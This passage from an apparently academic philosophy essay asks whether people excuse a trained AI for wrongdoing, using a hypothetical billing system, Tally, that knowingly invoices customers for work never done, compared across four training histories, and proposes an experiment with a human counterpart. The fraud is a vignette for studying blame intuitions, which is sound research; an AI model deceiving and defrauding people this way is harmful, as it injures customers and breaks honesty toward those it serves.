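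Sorting intuitions like this requires a prior view of what excuses people, so it may look circular. The circularity is a problem for ultimate sources but not for ignorance, because compatibilists and incompatibilists agree about ignorance and disagree about ultimate sources. Asking philosophers instead of the public would not help, since philosophers are also divided about ultimate sources.

Even a stable and well-founded intuition may reveal only the concept we happen to have. In *The folk psychological roots of free will*, Shepherd separates what shapes our ordinary concept of free will from which concept we ought to adopt, and thinks the two questions are connected in complex ways. Someone could accept that people ordinarily excuse an engineered agent and still argue that they shouldn't.

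### One fraud with four histories

An intuition about a trained system could be good or bad evidence, depending on what produces it. Suppose a company trains an AI system, Tally, to handle its billing, and Tally later invoices thousands of customers for work it knows nobody did. The company either intended the fraud or didn't, and the training either erased Tally's commitment to honesty or never gave it one.

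This makes four versions. In one, the company trains Tally from the start to cheat. In another, it rewards Tally from the start for bringing in money and forgets about honesty, and the fraud surprises everyone. In the other two, Tally has billed honestly for two years and has refused when employees asked it to pad invoices. The company then either retrains it to cheat or installs a routine update that accidentally removes its honesty.

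The table shows what each explanation of the human results predicts if people judge Tally as they judge humans. "Less" means people should blame Tally less than they would blame a similar agent to whom that explanation does not apply. All twenty predictions are untested.

| Explanation of the human results | Built to cheat | Built without honesty by accident | Retrained to cheat | Honesty erased by accident | Status |
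|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of ultimate source | Less | Less | Less | Less | Untested |
| Intentional manipulator | Less | No change | Less | No change | Untested |
| Bypassing of reasoning | No change | No change | Less | Less | Untested |
| Deep self discordance | No change | No change | Less | Less | Untested |
| Scope | Less, if only Tally is affected | Less, if only Tally is affected | Less, if only Tally is affected | Less, if only Tally is affected | Untested |

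Several of these explanations may be right at once. If so, their effects should add up, and people would blame Tally least when the company retrained it to cheat.

Bypassing of reasoning and deep self discordance give the same predictions here, because both updates go round Tally's reasoning and both leave it acting against its old values. A further version could separate them. Suppose Tally cheated from the beginning, engineers then trained it to be honest, and a later update restored its old habits. The update bypasses Tally's reasoning, but the fraud is in character, so only the bypassing explanation predicts less blame. (This assumes that readers don't regard the honest period as showing the real Tally.)

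None of the five explanations would make the original inference work as it stands. If people excuse Tally because it is not the ultimate source of what it does, the same is true of every human if determinism is true, so their reaction gives no reason to excuse AI systems in particular. If they excuse Tally because the company wanted the fraud, their reaction doesn't extend to systems that do harm by accident. If they are reacting to bypassing or to a conflict with Tally's deep self, their reaction applies only to systems that had other values before. If they are reacting to scope, it applies only to systems with an unusual history. Gudmunsen's rule is meant to excuse nearly all AI systems and few humans, but the experiments on humans give it little support.

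### Creation and overwriting

A neural network normally starts with random settings, so its initial training is more like Diana's design of Ernie than like the dean's treatment of Beth.

Hakli and Mäkelä extend their argument from Beth to robots using a passage in which Mele imagines a devil who creates an agent with desires she cannot shed. Mele grants that the devil does not bypass her control over her mental life, because she had none at the time, but he still counts the desires as compelled. The intuition about Beth doesn't directly support extending the argument to this created agent. According to Gudmunsen's thesis, Mele's later work says he expects compatibilists to judge Ernie free and responsible.

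Sripada thinks that ordinary people do not find agents like Ernie unfree either. He mentions studies in which people readily ascribed free will and responsibility to agents whose basic values came entirely from factors outside their control. He suggests that people don't care whether an agent's basic values came from biology, luck or even a manipulator, but do care about anything that stops the agent from acting on those values.

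If Sripada is right, the training described in most stories about trained AI should not make the AI seem unfree. But he gives no figures for these studies and refers readers to a paper in preparation. De Marco and Cyr expect the opposite reaction to Ernie, though Feltz's result for genetic programming partly supports Sripada.

Real systems don't fit either pattern neatly. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) traces a language model's behaviour to design decisions, training data, safety fine-tuning and patterns of use. Developers usually train a model to predict text before they fine-tune it, so it already has dispositions that fine-tuning can change. Those dispositions may not amount to *values*, though, because a model that has only learned to predict text can continue a swindler's letter as easily as a saint's and probably favours neither. When readers of a story learn only that a company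 "trained" the system, some may therefore regard fine-tuning as the last stage of creation and others as a kind of brainwashing.

People may also treat a criticism of the designer as an excuse for the product. Gudmunsen's thesis discusses Chomanski's argument that programming artificial people to find their deepest fulfilment in serving humans is manipulative, because it leaves them only one kind of life they could realistically choose. Even if the programmers are at fault, a servant who steals from a guest isn't necessarily blameless, but a reader who disapproves of the project may well rate the servant as less responsible.

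### Which agents readers compare the system with

Readers thought Katie less free when upbringing controlled only her than when it controlled everyone. Training doesn't set Tally apart if readers compare it with other AI systems, because developers train all of them. If they compare it with human accountants, Tally belongs to a group with a very strange origin, and nobody has tested how people judge a group like this.

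Latham and Tierney's finding might not apply to machines even if readers compared Tally only with other AI systems. A self-protective motive may have raised Katie's ratings when everyone was like her, but it would not raise Tally's, because readers can decide that no AI system is responsible without excusing anyone they know. They might therefore excuse all AI systems more readily than all humans, even if training affected both in the same way.

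### Doubts about the machine's mind

Many people doubt that Tally has any values, so they will not ask who gave it those values. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that a responsible agent must be able to commit itself to an action and later justify or disown it. The paper denies that transformer-based systems, the kind of neural network behind current language models, can do this, arguing that they learn statistical regularities in language without grasping meaning. Training matters to this argument only as evidence of what the systems can do. On this view, a system that arose by chance with exactly the same abilities would be no more responsible.

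A participant who thinks this way will give Tally a low rating whatever its history. Suppose that blame for a human falls from 6 to 4 on a seven-point scale when somebody overwrites his values. If blame for Tally starts at 2 because people doubt that it has a mind, it can fall by only one point. A researcher might conclude that history matters less for machines, when the scale had too little room to show its effect. This could partly explain why it made no difference in the study by Nahmias, Allen and Loveall whether robots learned their abilities or came with them. It is probably not the whole explanation, because the robots' average ratings were close to the midpoint and could have fallen further.

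Asking participants for their reasons isn't enough to solve the problem, because "It was only programmed" may mean that somebody else chose the system's values, or that it has no values at all. Hakli and Mäkelä mention both ideas when they say that we tend to think of robots as engineered by somebody else, but also as mechanical, narrow in their aims and without feelings. Their argument assumes that the robot has a full mind, but the firm intuition they want to justify may well come from the belief that it has none. If so, the argument could be sound and still not explain why people have the intuition.

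### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers can vary several features of a story independently, as Shepherd did in a study with 456 participants. They read about Mr. Q, who struggles not to shout obscenities when he is angry, and whose boss has just provoked him. The versions differed in whether Mr. Q's universe determines what he does, whether the mechanism that controls his impulses is conscious, and whether it works on this occasion. Agreement that he acted of his own free will averaged 5.51 out of 7 when his universe was undetermined and his control was conscious and successful, and 2.88 when all three features were reversed.

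On average across the other features, an undetermined universe raised ratings by about 1.2 points, and conscious control and successful control each raised them by about 0.7. The size of each effect did not depend significantly on the other features. The result for successful control is the hardest to interpret because Mr. Q swears when his control fails and keeps quiet when it works, so participants were comparing a bad act with a good one.

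An experiment on trained AI could keep the act the same. Half of the participants would read about Tally, and half about Tom, a human accountant who sends the same false invoices. Each agent would have one of five histories: the four in the table, and one in which nobody designed the agent. This fifth history would be an ordinary upbringing for Tom and a long process of unguided digital evolution for Tally. In the other versions, a company would design Tom as an embryo or alter his values overnight. These stories are far-fetched, but they give the human and the machine matching origins.

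The third feature would be the agent's mind. Half of the participants in each group would read that the agent consciously understood what it was doing and had feelings. The others would read that it produced the invoices without awareness or feeling, which for Tom would mean being in an automatic state like sleepwalking. Telling people that a machine has a mind may not convince them, since participants rated Joo's Tay below the midpoint for mind despite his hobbies and his dog. After the questions about blame, researchers should therefore also ask participants what they believe the agent understood and felt.

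Two agents, five histories and two kinds of mind make 20 versions, so 100 readers for each would require 2,000 people. One important test, whether overwriting an agent's values lowers blame more for Tom than for Tally, would compare four groups of 400. If individual ratings vary about as much as they did in Shepherd's study, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of roughly half a point. Latham and Tierney lost almost a third of their sample to comprehension checks and unanswered questions, so recruiting about 3,000 people would be sensible.

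The comprehension questions should cover only events in the story, such as whether Tally had billed honestly before and whether the company wanted the fraud. Asking whether Tally could have refused would exclude people for their views about freedom. People who doubt that Tally has a mind should stay in the sample, because their doubts are part of what the experiment measures. A question about deep-self discordance should not mention the company, for the reason Björnsson gave when he removed Dr. Z from Sripada's questions.

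Participants would rate blame for the agent and the company separately, then choose the statement closest to what they meant by blaming the agent: that it caused the loss, that somebody should correct it, that its owner or employer should pay, or that it deserves condemnation. To test for basic desert, they would also say whether the agent would still deserve blame or punishment if neither would do anyone any good. The answers about Tom would show how many people accept basic desert even for a human.

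If step 2 is right, participants who believe that Tally has a mind should blame it more when it evolved than when a company made it. If they blame it equally in all five versions, and blame it less only when they think it has no mind, then its origin does not make it seem blameless. If overwriting lowers blame by the same amount for Tally as for Tom, among participants who use "blame" to mean that the agent deserves it, then the intuition about a retrained system would be as good evidence as the intuition about Beth, but it would not extend to a system that a company had built from scratch.
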